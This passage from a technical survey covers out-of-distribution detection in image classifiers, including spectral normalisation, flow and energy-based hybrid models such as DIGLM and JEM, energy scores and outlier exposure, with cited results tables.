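The usual remedy limits how much the network may shrink or stretch distances:

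K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes from having large effects. Residual connections help maintain the lower bound. A residual layer outputs x + g(x), and if g multiplies distances by at most c, where c < 1, the layer changes them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation limits c by rescaling the weights of each layer. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

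The evidence for constraining the network is mixed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used Gaussian processes on the features instead of a density model. With a constrained network, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one method and from 0.876 to 0.958 for another. But the unconstrained network was a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a wide ResNet, so the gain may come from the architecture.

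Other results are consistent with this. Mukhoti and colleagues' density scored 0.517 on ImageNet-O with VGG-16 features, close to guessing. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to residual connections, and reports that also training the network to reconstruct its input does not prevent it. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), adding spectral normalisation to a ResNet-18 barely changed detection (0.941 for SVHN with it, 0.945 without). That test allowed a factor of 3 per layer, which is too loose for the lower bound above to hold.

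*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) gives the clearest support for spectral normalisation. The technique helped all eight methods tested preserve the relative distances between neighbouring inputs, while weight decay, a more general form of regularisation, did not. Spectral normalisation also raised the correlation between estimated uncertainty and true risk by about 0.1 in the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features.

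Preventing collapse also works against the reason for using features. Densities on features improve on pixel densities because the features discard much of the information about distances between pixel values, but spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images means those same pixel distances. What an encoder should discard depends on the use. DINOv2's features hardly change when a photograph is blurred, so a density model can barely detect the damage, but the classifier's answer may also stay correct. Giving a house number the features of a truck would have no such benefit, because the classifier's answer would be wrong.

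Reversible networks rule out exact collapse because they never map two different inputs to the same features. According to van Amersfoort and colleagues, these networks need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

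## Classifiers built on shared invertible features

A normalizing flow rules out exact feature collapse, and its density applies to the input itself rather than to a compressed version. In *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, Nalisnick and colleagues therefore used one flow for both the generative and discriminative parts of a hybrid model, which they call a deep invertible generalized linear model (DIGLM).

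### One pass for the class and the density

The flow turns an input x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. A linear layer computes the class scores from z, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

p(y, x) = p(y | f(x)) · p_z(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

The first factor is the classifier, and the product of the other two is the flow's density. Both parts use the same z, so one pass through the network gives p(y|x) and an exact p(x). Papamakarios and colleagues describe the flow as all the layers of a deep classifier except the last.

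Unlabelled images can also help train the shared features, through p(x) alone. With 1,000 labelled MNIST digits, the model's error was 6.61%. Adding the remaining digits without their labels cut it to 0.99%, although two other training techniques contributed to that result.

### The weight on the density

Nalisnick and colleagues train the whole network to maximise

Σ [log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)]

where the sum runs over the training examples. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary maximum likelihood, but the label then has almost no influence. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% loses only 3.3 bits per image. At 2.23 bits per dimension, the flow spends about 6,850 bits on the pixels of one house number. Improving the pixel fit by 0.1% is worth twice as much as knowing every label perfectly.

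If λ is 1/D, where D is the number of input values, the density term shrinks to 2.23 bits per image and the two terms are about the same size, but training no longer maximises the joint likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Lasserre, Bishop and Minka showed in 2006 that a weighted mixture of the two goals need not correspond to any single model.

The table shows the trade-off. The outliers are NotMNIST letters for MNIST and CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN. The last column is the classifier's average loss on these outliers after the rejection rule is applied.

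| Trained on | λ | Test error | Bits per dimension, own test images | Loss on outliers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.67% | 81.80 | 29.27 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 1.83 | 2.36 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 2.22% | 1.26 | 2.30 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 4.01% | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 4.60 |
| SVHN | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 5.06 |
| SVHN | 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 4.23 |
| SVHN | 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 2.69 |

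On MNIST, a small weight barely reduces accuracy. The fall in loss from 29.27 to 2.36 comes from the rejection rule. After a rejection, the model gives each digit a probability of about 10%, so the loss is about ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the image shows. Since 2.36 is close to this value, the hybrid must have rejected nearly all the letters.

On SVHN, the hybrid with the smallest weight did worse on outliers than the plain classifier. Its answers on CIFAR-10 had an average entropy of 1.15 nats, whereas the answer for a rejected image has an entropy above 2.2 nats, so the rule can have rejected at most about half of the CIFAR-10 images. The histograms of log p(x) show the two datasets clearly separated, so the threshold is probably too low. It is set to the lowest density of any training image, which means a single unusual image can lower it.

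Training on SVHN and testing on CIFAR-10 is also the easy direction, since an ordinary flow trained on house numbers already gives the photographs lower likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues concede that their rule is "not guaranteed to work in all settings". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, tested the hard direction by training their own version of the DIGLM on CIFAR-10. It gave house numbers higher likelihood than photographs, so sharing the flow with a classifier did not remove the inversion.

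Later work changed the classifier's input. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, a 2019 paper on a more flexible flow, uses features from intermediate layers as well as the last one. On MNIST, it obtained a decent classifier and a strong density model at every weight tested.

### One Gaussian per class

Another way to add labels is to give z a mixture density with one Gaussian for each class. The flow then models p(x|y), and Bayes' theorem gives the class. The determinant is the same for every class and cancels. If all the Gaussians have the identity as their covariance matrix and class y has its centre at μ_y, then

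log p(y|x) = log p(y) + μ_y · z − ½‖μ_y‖² + a term that is the same for all classes

This is again a linear classifier on z, but its weights are the centres of the density's clusters, so changing the classifier also changes the density. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024) uses several such clusters as prototypes and applies the term "hybrid" only to models that train a separate classifier.

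In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found that training conditional generative models by maximum likelihood makes them poor classifiers. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 in three ways.

| Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Extra weight on classification | 83.2% | 3.54 |
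| Extra weight, with a few latent values acting as class scores | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The extra weight raised accuracy by 26 percentage points but worsened the fit by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image. Ignoring the label increases the loss by only 3.3 bits per image, so this tradeoff would never improve the likelihood.

A model can have good accuracy without treating a cat labelled "truck" as an outlier. To assign 99.999% probability to the right class out of ten, it needs a log-likelihood gap of only 13.8 nats between that class and the others. The negative log-likelihood of the whole image is about 7,500 nats, and it varies between images by far more than 13.8 nats.

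Fetaya and colleagues then blended pairs of real images from different classes, pixel by pixel. On MNIST, the blends were less likely than the original digits, as they should be. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more likely than the real photographs, and every blend passed a threshold that only 78.6% of real test images passed. Averaging two unrelated images halves the pixel variance, so the blends' low contrast probably explains much of their high likelihood.

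CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than MNIST, which might also have explained the difference. To rule that out, they pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The classifier was still 98% accurate, but the blends again scored as more likely than real images. They attribute the difference to how much of an image's detail is unrelated to its class.

This weakness also helps an attacker. One attack starts from a real image of another class and changes it to resemble the image the attacker wants misclassified. It evaded both the classifier and the density threshold on every CIFAR-10 image, but on no MNIST image.

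A nearly exact density does not guarantee safety either. In a construction by Fetaya and colleagues, almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, and tiny shares of both classes lie inside the ball. The model is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. Suppose the space has 3,072 dimensions, the shell is 0.01 thick, and the ball actually contains one in a thousand points of class 0 and one in a million of class 1. The model places only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of class 0 inside the ball, so it assigns everything there to class 1.

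The model's divergence from the true distribution is only about 0.01 nats. Yet an inward move of at most 0.01 is enough to make the model misclassify an input from the shell, which holds almost half of the data. The input's likelihood rises as it moves, so a lower limit on density cannot exclude it.

### The information-bottleneck reply

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, blame the training objective rather than generative classifiers themselves. Training on plain class likelihood pulls each image towards its own class centre but does not push it away from the others. The centres therefore tend to drift together, and the model eventually describes images without regard to class.

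Their remedy comes from the information bottleneck, a training goal that discards as much information about the input as possible while keeping what predicts the class. A flow discards nothing, so they add faint noise to the pixels and reward the network for amplifying it. As the noise shrinks, this goal reduces to minimising

−log p(x) − β log p(y|x)

where p(x) is the density under the whole mixture. The second term supplies the missing push, because it falls only when the right class gains on the others. Setting β = 1 recovers plain class likelihood. Setting β = D gives the same balance as λ = 1/D in the DIGLM, so in practice the two methods differ mainly in the latent density.

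The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The AUROC is an average over four kinds of outlier, using the typicality test on single images.

| Training | Classification error | Bits per dimension | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density only | – | 4.80 | 0.745 |
| Class likelihood (β = 1) | 61.75% | 4.81 | 0.739 |
| Bottleneck (β = D) | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.688 |
| Classification only | 8.72% | 17.27 | 0.613 |
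| Ordinary ResNet | 6.51% | – | – |

The reply succeeds on accuracy. A similar invertible network trained as an ordinary classifier had an error of 9.22%, so much of the remaining gap to the ResNet comes from the invertible architecture. Energy-based hybrids do not have to be invertible. The bottleneck model's confidence also matched its accuracy better than the ResNet's did, and its class predictions became more uncertain on outliers.

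Outlier detection did not improve overall. AUROC fell from the density-only flow's 0.857 to 0.673 on drawings and from 0.911 to 0.772 on photographs with added noise, but rose from 0.707 to 0.788 on photographs with altered colours. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, both models performed close to chance. The density-only flow, which was trained without labels, did better in Ardizzone and colleagues' own averages, although they call the two models comparable at detecting outliers.

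### Separate clusters as a defence against outliers

A mixture in latent space might help with outliers even when it isn't used for classification. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) start from the shape of the data. A continuous invertible map cannot split one connected set of points into two without leaving a region that connects them, and outliers can fall in that region.

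They showed this with two clusters of points on a plane. With a single Gaussian as the latent density, a flow gave points midway between the clusters an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for the data. With one Gaussian per cluster, the average for the midway points fell to −40.11.

The same change worked on a small image problem. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on the trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST, with the two latent centres at +50 and −50 along one coordinate. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, and the digits now had lower likelihoods than the clothes. A latent value halfway between the centres adds 50²/2, or 1,250 nats, to the negative log-likelihood, so that single coordinate could account for most of the rise. Training an ordinary Glow on only one of the two classes had a much smaller effect, which suggests that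 the separation matters more than simpler data.

*Hierarchical Gaussian Mixture Normalizing Flow Modeling for Unified Anomaly Detection* (2024) offers a related explanation, based on a rough analysis of a flow with one layer. If all training data must map to one centre, a coupling layer can achieve this with a shift that hardly depends on the input, and the same shift moves abnormal inputs to the centre too. With separate centres, the shift has to depend on the input.

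The method did not extend well to photographs. Even a single class of CIFAR-10 was too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi picked one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The mixture lowered the likelihood of house numbers under a VAE but had only a limited effect with Glow.

### Sharing an encoder instead

Hongjie Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the shared part be invertible. In their OpenHybrid model, an ordinary encoder reduces each image to 512 features, which both a classifier and a flow take as input. Training the classifier and the flow also adjusts the encoder, whereas fitting a flow to the features of a finished classifier leaves the encoder unchanged.

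They tested it mainly on open set recognition, in which the outliers are classes withheld from the same dataset. With six CIFAR-10 classes for training and four withheld, OpenHybrid's AUROC was 0.950, against 0.677 for softmax confidence and 0.583 for their DIGLM. Training the encoder jointly also worked better than training it first and freezing it, with an F-score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.865 against 0.791.

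The inversion disappeared as well, with an AUROC of 0.998 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder turns the data's many clusters into a shape that a flow can model well, but say they cannot prove it.

In *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao and Zhang (2022) object that OpenHybrid treats p(h), the density of the features, as if it were p(x). They apply spectral normalisation to the encoder so that it roughly preserves volumes, which would make the two densities similar. They also train all the weights together, with λ = 0.06 for images. Their classifier reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.0% for an ordinary one. The table compares AUROCs.

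| Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHybrid | 0.998 | 0.951 | 0.856 |
| Deep hybrid model without spectral normalisation | 0.998 | 0.951 | 0.945 |
| Deep hybrid model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The explanation for these scores is doubtful. If p(h) matched p(x), one would expect it to show the same inversion that flows show on pixels. Cao and Zhang also warn that preserving volume too strictly makes outliers harder to detect. Their theorem requires each residual branch to stretch distances by a factor below 1. For images they set the limit at 6, arguing that the usual estimate of this factor is much too high for convolutional layers.

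A later reimplementation did not reproduce the reported scores. An AUROC that rounds to 1.000 means that the model misordered fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of an inlier and an outlier, even when the two sets were photographs with similar textures. Cao and Zhang released no code, so Schlumbom and Frank (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rebuilt the method and filled in details missing from its description. Their version detected outliers well but never perfectly, and they conclude that a perfect score is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

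Schlumbom and Frank also found that the classifier and the density model conflict, and that the features collapse unless the two are balanced carefully. This can happen because an encoder that is free to change its features can raise the density score by shrinking them. For example, halving all 512 features in OpenHybrid would add 512 bits to the log-density of every image, and the classifier could compensate by doubling its weights, so the score would improve without the model learning anything about the images.

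A flow applied directly to the input cannot raise its likelihood merely by shrinking the data, because its determinant accounts for the shrinking. Fixing the volume also prevents collapse. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) describes a detector that pulls training data towards a single centre through a volume-preserving flow. But fixing the volume does not stop flows trained on pixels from assigning higher likelihoods to outliers, since the constant-volume Glow of 2018 still ranked house numbers above photographs.

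## Joint energy-based models

A flow hybrid has to use an invertible network, which tends to reduce accuracy. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) avoid this constraint in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* by deriving a density from the logits of an ordinary classifier. They call the result a joint energy-based model (JEM).

### A density from the logits

A classifier computes a logit f(x)[y] for each class y. JEM uses the same numbers to define a joint density of inputs and labels:

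p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Here Z is an unknown constant, the same for every input and label. Summing over the classes gives the density of the input, and hence its energy:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y])

The energy is the negative LogSumExp (LSE) of the classifier's logits, so a high LSE means a high density. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives the usual softmax probabilities.

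Adding the same number c(x) to all the logits of an input leaves its class probabilities unchanged but adds c(x) to log p(x). In the earlier example of two classes centred on 1 and −1, the logits x and −x give the right class probabilities but the wrong density. Subtracting x²/2 from both logits corrects the density without changing the class probabilities.

| x | Probability of A | LSE with logits x and −x | LSE after adding −x²/2 to both |
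|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 3.00 | −1.50 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 10.00 | −40.00 |

Ordinary training does not favor either pair, because its loss depends only on the class probabilities. JEM adds a second loss term that favors one pair over the other.

### One training step

JEM maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. The second contains Z, which nobody can compute, but its gradient with respect to the network's weights needs only samples:

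∇ log p(x) = ∇LSE(x) − average of ∇LSE(x′) over samples x′ from the model

One training step therefore works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images x and compute the cross-entropy loss.
2. Draw starting images x′ from a replay buffer of 10,000 earlier samples. With a probability of 5%, start from random noise instead.
3. Apply 20 steps of Langevin dynamics to each one: x′ ← x′ + ∇LSE(x′) + 0.01ε. Here the gradient is with respect to the pixels, and ε is standard normal noise.
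4. Add LSE(x′) − LSE(x) to the cross-entropy loss and update the weights to reduce the total.
5. Put the new samples in the buffer.

Step 4 raises the density at real images and lowers it wherever the sampler ends up. If the model gives high density to images unlike the training data, the sampler should reach some of them, and training then lowers their density.

The buffer saves computation. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training iteration, and without the buffer Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps for stable training.

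Chains this short bias the gradient of log p(x) but leave the classification loss exact. Splitting the objective differently and training p(x|y) instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 30.1%.

The sampler also uses far too little noise. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to pixels that range from −1 to 1, but correct Langevin dynamics with steps of this size would need a standard deviation of 1.41. If the steps were small and the chains long, this ratio of step size to noise variance would produce samples from a density proportional to exp(20,000 × LSE). A higher LSE still means a more likely image, but the LSE is not a log-density in nats.

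### Results on CIFAR-10

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for a plain network and 67.6% for a Glow hybrid. Most of the gap between JEM and the plain network comes from leaving out batch normalisation, which rescales features using each batch's statistics. Removing it from the plain network raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. On CIFAR-100, JEM's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, while a plain network of the same design was badly overconfident.

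The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The blank images have every pixel set to zero.

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blank images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gradient norm | JEM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Top softmax probability | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
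| Top softmax probability | Plain network | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The gradient-norm score is −‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖, so an input counts as an outlier if the density changes steeply around it. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that a point with high density outside the typical set should be surrounded by much lower density.

This reasoning fails for a standard Gaussian. The gradient of its log-density at x is −x, so the gradient norm is about 55 for a typical sample in 3,072 dimensions and zero at the origin. The gradient norm therefore ranks the origin as the most ordinary point, as density does. With an earlier energy-based model by Du and Mordatch, the gradient norm scored 0.00 on blank images, so its success with JEM does not carry over to energy-based models in general.

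JEM's density removes Glow's inversion on SVHN, but the plain classifier's confidence, at 0.93, still separates the house numbers far better, even though a density model is supposed to catch outliers that the classifier misses. JEM's own softmax confidence also beats its density on all three sets of natural images.

Joint training does help on CelebA, where JEM's confidence reaches 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the plain network's. The density is also worth keeping, because it detects random noise perfectly, while JEM's confidence reaches only 0.41.

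### Why the inversion is weaker

Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that training with labels helps outlier detection. With density as the outlier score, Du and Mordatch's model, trained without labels, reached 0.50 on CIFAR-100, and JEM reached 0.67. But on SVHN, Du and Mordatch's model scored 0.63, close to JEM's 0.67, while a Glow trained with labels scored only 0.07. Labels therefore cannot explain most of the difference between energy-based models and flows on SVHN.

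JEM's improvement was also fragile in a replication. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, trained JEM twice with different random seeds. The first run matched the original accuracy almost exactly, at 92.88%, but the density's AUROC on SVHN peaked at 0.568 in one run and 0.608 in the other.

Knopov measured the energies at seven points in each run, and SVHN had the higher average density at 8 of these 14 checkpoints. One run moved in and out of this inversion late in training, while its accuracy stayed at about 92%. A network can classify CIFAR-10 well and still assign higher likelihood to house numbers. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* reports that JEM "consistently assigns higher likelihoods" to in-distribution data, but this does not hold across Knopov's runs.

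The sampled images suggest that JEM also still assigns higher density to simple images. Within each class, the samples with the highest density had a centred object on a white background, and those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds such as forests.

The inversion may be weaker in energy-based models such as JEM because they estimate the true density only loosely. JEM's loss compares real images with the output of a short, biased sampler, so its LSE behaves partly like the score of a detector trained to tell the two apart. In the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, the outliers had higher true density than the inliers, and an energy-based model underestimated the difference.

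The effect of architecture is harder to isolate because these comparisons change both the network and the training method. Unlike a flow, JEM's network does not have to encode every pixel, which could reduce the influence of fine detail.

Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, offer some evidence from a larger model that is not a classifier. They trained a transformer on compressed ImageNet photographs and aligned its internal features with those of DINOv2. Its energy detected outliers better than the denoising error of comparable diffusion models did. Adding the same alignment to a diffusion model made little difference to its score, so they conclude that alignment alone does not explain the gap.

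But the energy is computed directly from the aligned features, unlike the denoising error, so alignment may matter more for an energy model. The test's outliers were photographs of plants, animals, scenes, places and textures. None was as smooth as SVHN, so the test does not show whether the inversion would return.

Energy models that generate better samples do not necessarily detect outliers better. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) describes an energy model trained on MNIST whose best checkpoints for detecting outliers were not consistently its best for generating digits.

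### The energy score of a plain classifier

In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed using LSE as an outlier score for a classifier that has had no generative training. The score costs nothing extra, since the logits are already available. It is closely related to softmax confidence:

LSE(x) = largest logit − log(top softmax probability)

For a confident prediction, the last term is close to zero, so the energy score nearly equals the largest logit. Two images that both get 99.9% confidence can still have very different largest logits, and therefore very different energy scores.

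*Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) lists results for both scores on the same classifiers. The similar outliers are other small photographs of objects, and the dissimilar ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. The last two columns give the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

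| Trained on | Outliers | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | Accepted, softmax | Accepted, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.880 | 0.876 | 48% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar | 0.907 | 0.912 | 32% | 42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.803 | 0.809 | 55% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dissimilar | 0.778 | 0.798 | 59% | 57% |

The AUROCs are similar, but on CIFAR-10 the energy score accepts many more outliers at the chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on auxiliary outliers to widen the energy gap between inliers and outliers.

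On SVHN, the energy score of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 0.918, compared with 0.67 for the same quantity in JEM. The networks differ, so the comparison is not exact, but LSE seems to detect SVHN images better when it is not trained as a density.

Xu and Yang describe the energy score as provably aligned with input density. This is true if the JEM formula defines the density, but classification training does not make that density match the data. The two pairs of logits in the earlier table have the same classification loss but very different densities. The score more likely succeeds because a familiar object strongly activates the features of its class, which produces a large logit.

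### Far from the training data

The same argument that makes a ReLU network overconfident far from the data also undermines the energy score. Far enough out along the ray αx, each logit is a straight line in α:

f(αx)[k] = α a_k + b_k

LSE lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes. So if any slope a_k is positive, LSE grows without limit as α increases, and the input looks more normal the further it moves from the training data.

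The logits x and −x show this in one dimension. LSE is 1.13 at the centre of class A and 10.00 at x = 10, so the distant point looks more in-distribution under the energy score. The classifier's confidence is also almost 1 there, so both scores fail on the same input. The energy score can detect a distant input only in directions where every logit eventually falls.

Such a classifier does not define a probability density on an unbounded space. If the largest slope is zero or positive throughout some cone of directions, exp(LSE) does not shrink towards zero there, and because the cone has infinite volume, Z is infinite. Z can be finite only if LSE falls in almost every direction, and cross-entropy does not encourage this.

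Pixel values are bounded, so Z is finite for images, and Knopov's sampler clips its samples to the valid range. JEM's contrast term can also push the density down far from the data, but only in regions the sampler reaches. The problem is more serious for measurements without natural limits, such as payments or sensor readings. There is little evidence on such data because researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost exclusively on images, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out.

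Xu and Yang's method happens to remove the unlimited growth. A logit is a sum of feature-weight products, and their method caps each product at a threshold λ. They introduced the cap because a few weights tend to dominate a prediction and an outlier can trigger them by chance. The cap raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.918 to 0.954.

With D features, the cap also keeps each logit below Dλ plus a constant, so LSE cannot grow without bound. But LSE may level off instead of falling, and then the integral is still infinite.

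### Unstable training

The models in the 2019 experiments regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with lower learning rates or more sampling steps. They traced the problem to the replay buffer, which occasionally supplied a sample with much higher energy than random noise. The gradient from that sample was large enough to ruin the model. Clipping gradients or ignoring such samples either failed to stabilise training or made the model worse.

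Knopov's experiments show the same pattern seven years later. All four of his runs seemed healthy for more than a hundred epochs before collapsing between epochs 115 and 132. In the two collapses he recorded in full, the average LSE of the samples fell from about 0.3 to about −38 within one epoch, and test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%.

Two of the four runs used a new sampler, which replaced half of the noisy Langevin steps with noiseless ones. The average AUROC over five sets of outliers was 0.708 with the new sampler and 0.702 with the old one. This difference is smaller than the one between the two runs with the new sampler. Knopov estimates that showing the samplers to be equivalent would take about 12 runs of each, or 680 hours on one A100 graphics card.

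He also tried moving each test image uphill in density before scoring it, and this lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.568 to 0.500.

### Later variants

The table compares JEM with four later models on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ from real ones in the features of a pretrained network. Lower scores are better, but scores from different papers are only roughly comparable because they depend on the code used.

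| Model | How it trains the density | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Langevin samples | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM | Langevin samples, with a smoother energy function | 95.5% | 9.4 |
| EB-JDAT | Langevin samples and adversarial examples | 90.4% | 27.4 |
| Dual adversarial training | Auxiliary images moved towards high density | 91.9% | 9.1 |
| EGC | Removing noise from images | 95.9% | 3.3 |

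Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, drop Langevin sampling. They start from photographs outside the training set and alter them to increase their LSE, without adding noise. The network then learns to tell these altered images from real ones, using σ(LSE), where σ is the logistic function, as the probability that an image is real.

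With this loss, an altered image's influence on the model's weights is proportional to σ(LSE). A sample with an LSE of −38, like those in Knopov's collapses, would have its influence scaled by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, too little to do any damage. The second use of adversarial training is to train the classifier on images altered to mislead it.

None of Yin and colleagues' runs diverged, and their method works on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Their best image generator reached an FID of 3.29 there and an accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 78.3% for the classifier they started from.

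However, the new loss no longer estimates a density. Yin and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions LSE is zero for every input the training distribution can produce, common or rare, and at most zero elsewhere. This does not guarantee that an outlier's LSE is below zero. The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, and its last column is for a classifier that had only adversarial training.

| Outliers | Energy | Top softmax probability | Top softmax probability, adversarial training only |
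|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.801 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.850 |

Softmax confidence is again a better outlier score than energy on natural images, but generative training did not improve it there. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues report outlier results only for their smallest model. That model's softmax confidence scored 0.881 on SVHN, compared with 0.924 for the same network with adversarial training alone.

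EB-JDAT is mainly a defence against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause errors. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Your Classifier Can Do More* that such changes usually raise an image's energy. During training, they search for the small change that raises the energy most, then adjust the network to close the gap in energy between the original and changed images.

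Accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose to 66.3%, from 4.3% for JEM. Adversarial training of the classifier alone collapsed at epoch 41, and adding the new energy term prevented this. But in that comparison Jiang and colleagues did not test JEM's sampling term without the new term, so the result does not show that the new term stabilises JEM itself. Their only ImageNet training used 100 classes at 64 × 64 pixels, and their main experiments do not include outlier detection.

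EGC, a hybrid of an energy-based classifier and a diffusion model, needs no sampling during training. It learns the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image by removing noise, and this gradient does not depend on the normalizing constant Z, which is the same for every image. Yin and colleagues report that EGC reaches 78.9% accuracy and an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, but only 13.6% accuracy under adversarial attack. They do not include EGC in their comparison of outlier detectors.

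## Training density and energy models with auxiliary outliers

JEM lowers the density at images from its own sampler, which may never produce the outliers the model should detect. One can instead collect real data from outside the training distribution, known as auxiliary outliers, and lower the density at those points directly. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) adds a second loss, computed on such outliers, to whatever loss the model already has. For a classifier, the second loss rewards uniform predictions on the outliers, but a density model needs a different one.

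### A margin between two images

For density models of images, Hendrycks and colleagues pair each training image x_in with an auxiliary image x_out and use the loss

max(0, n + NLL(x_in) − NLL(x_out))

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood in bits and n is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier costs at least one bit per pixel more than the training image. Suppose the training image costs 9,600 bits and the outlier 9,000. With 1,024 pixels the loss is 1,624, and it reaches zero only when the outlier costs 1,024 bits more than the training image.

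They trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, then fine-tuned it with this loss for two epochs. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. The table gives AUROCs.

| Outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places | 0.748 | 0.893 |
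| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Two-valued random noise | 0.442 | 0.565 |

Fine-tuning removes the inversion on SVHN, but detection is still weak. At a threshold that flags 95% of SVHN images as outliers, the fine-tuned model also flags 87% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 99% before fine-tuning.

Outlier exposure also improved detection on text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and took auxiliary outliers from Wikipedia articles. The added loss trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word in outlier text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model that did this perfectly would have a loss of 13.3 bits per word on such text. For passages of 70 words, the average AUROC over several kinds of unfamiliar text rose from 0.812 to 0.992. For a model that predicts single characters, it rose from 0.775 to 0.863 on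 passages of 150 characters.

### Energy margins

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, apply the idea to a classifier's energy E(x), the negative LogSumExp of its logits. Their added loss has two thresholds:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

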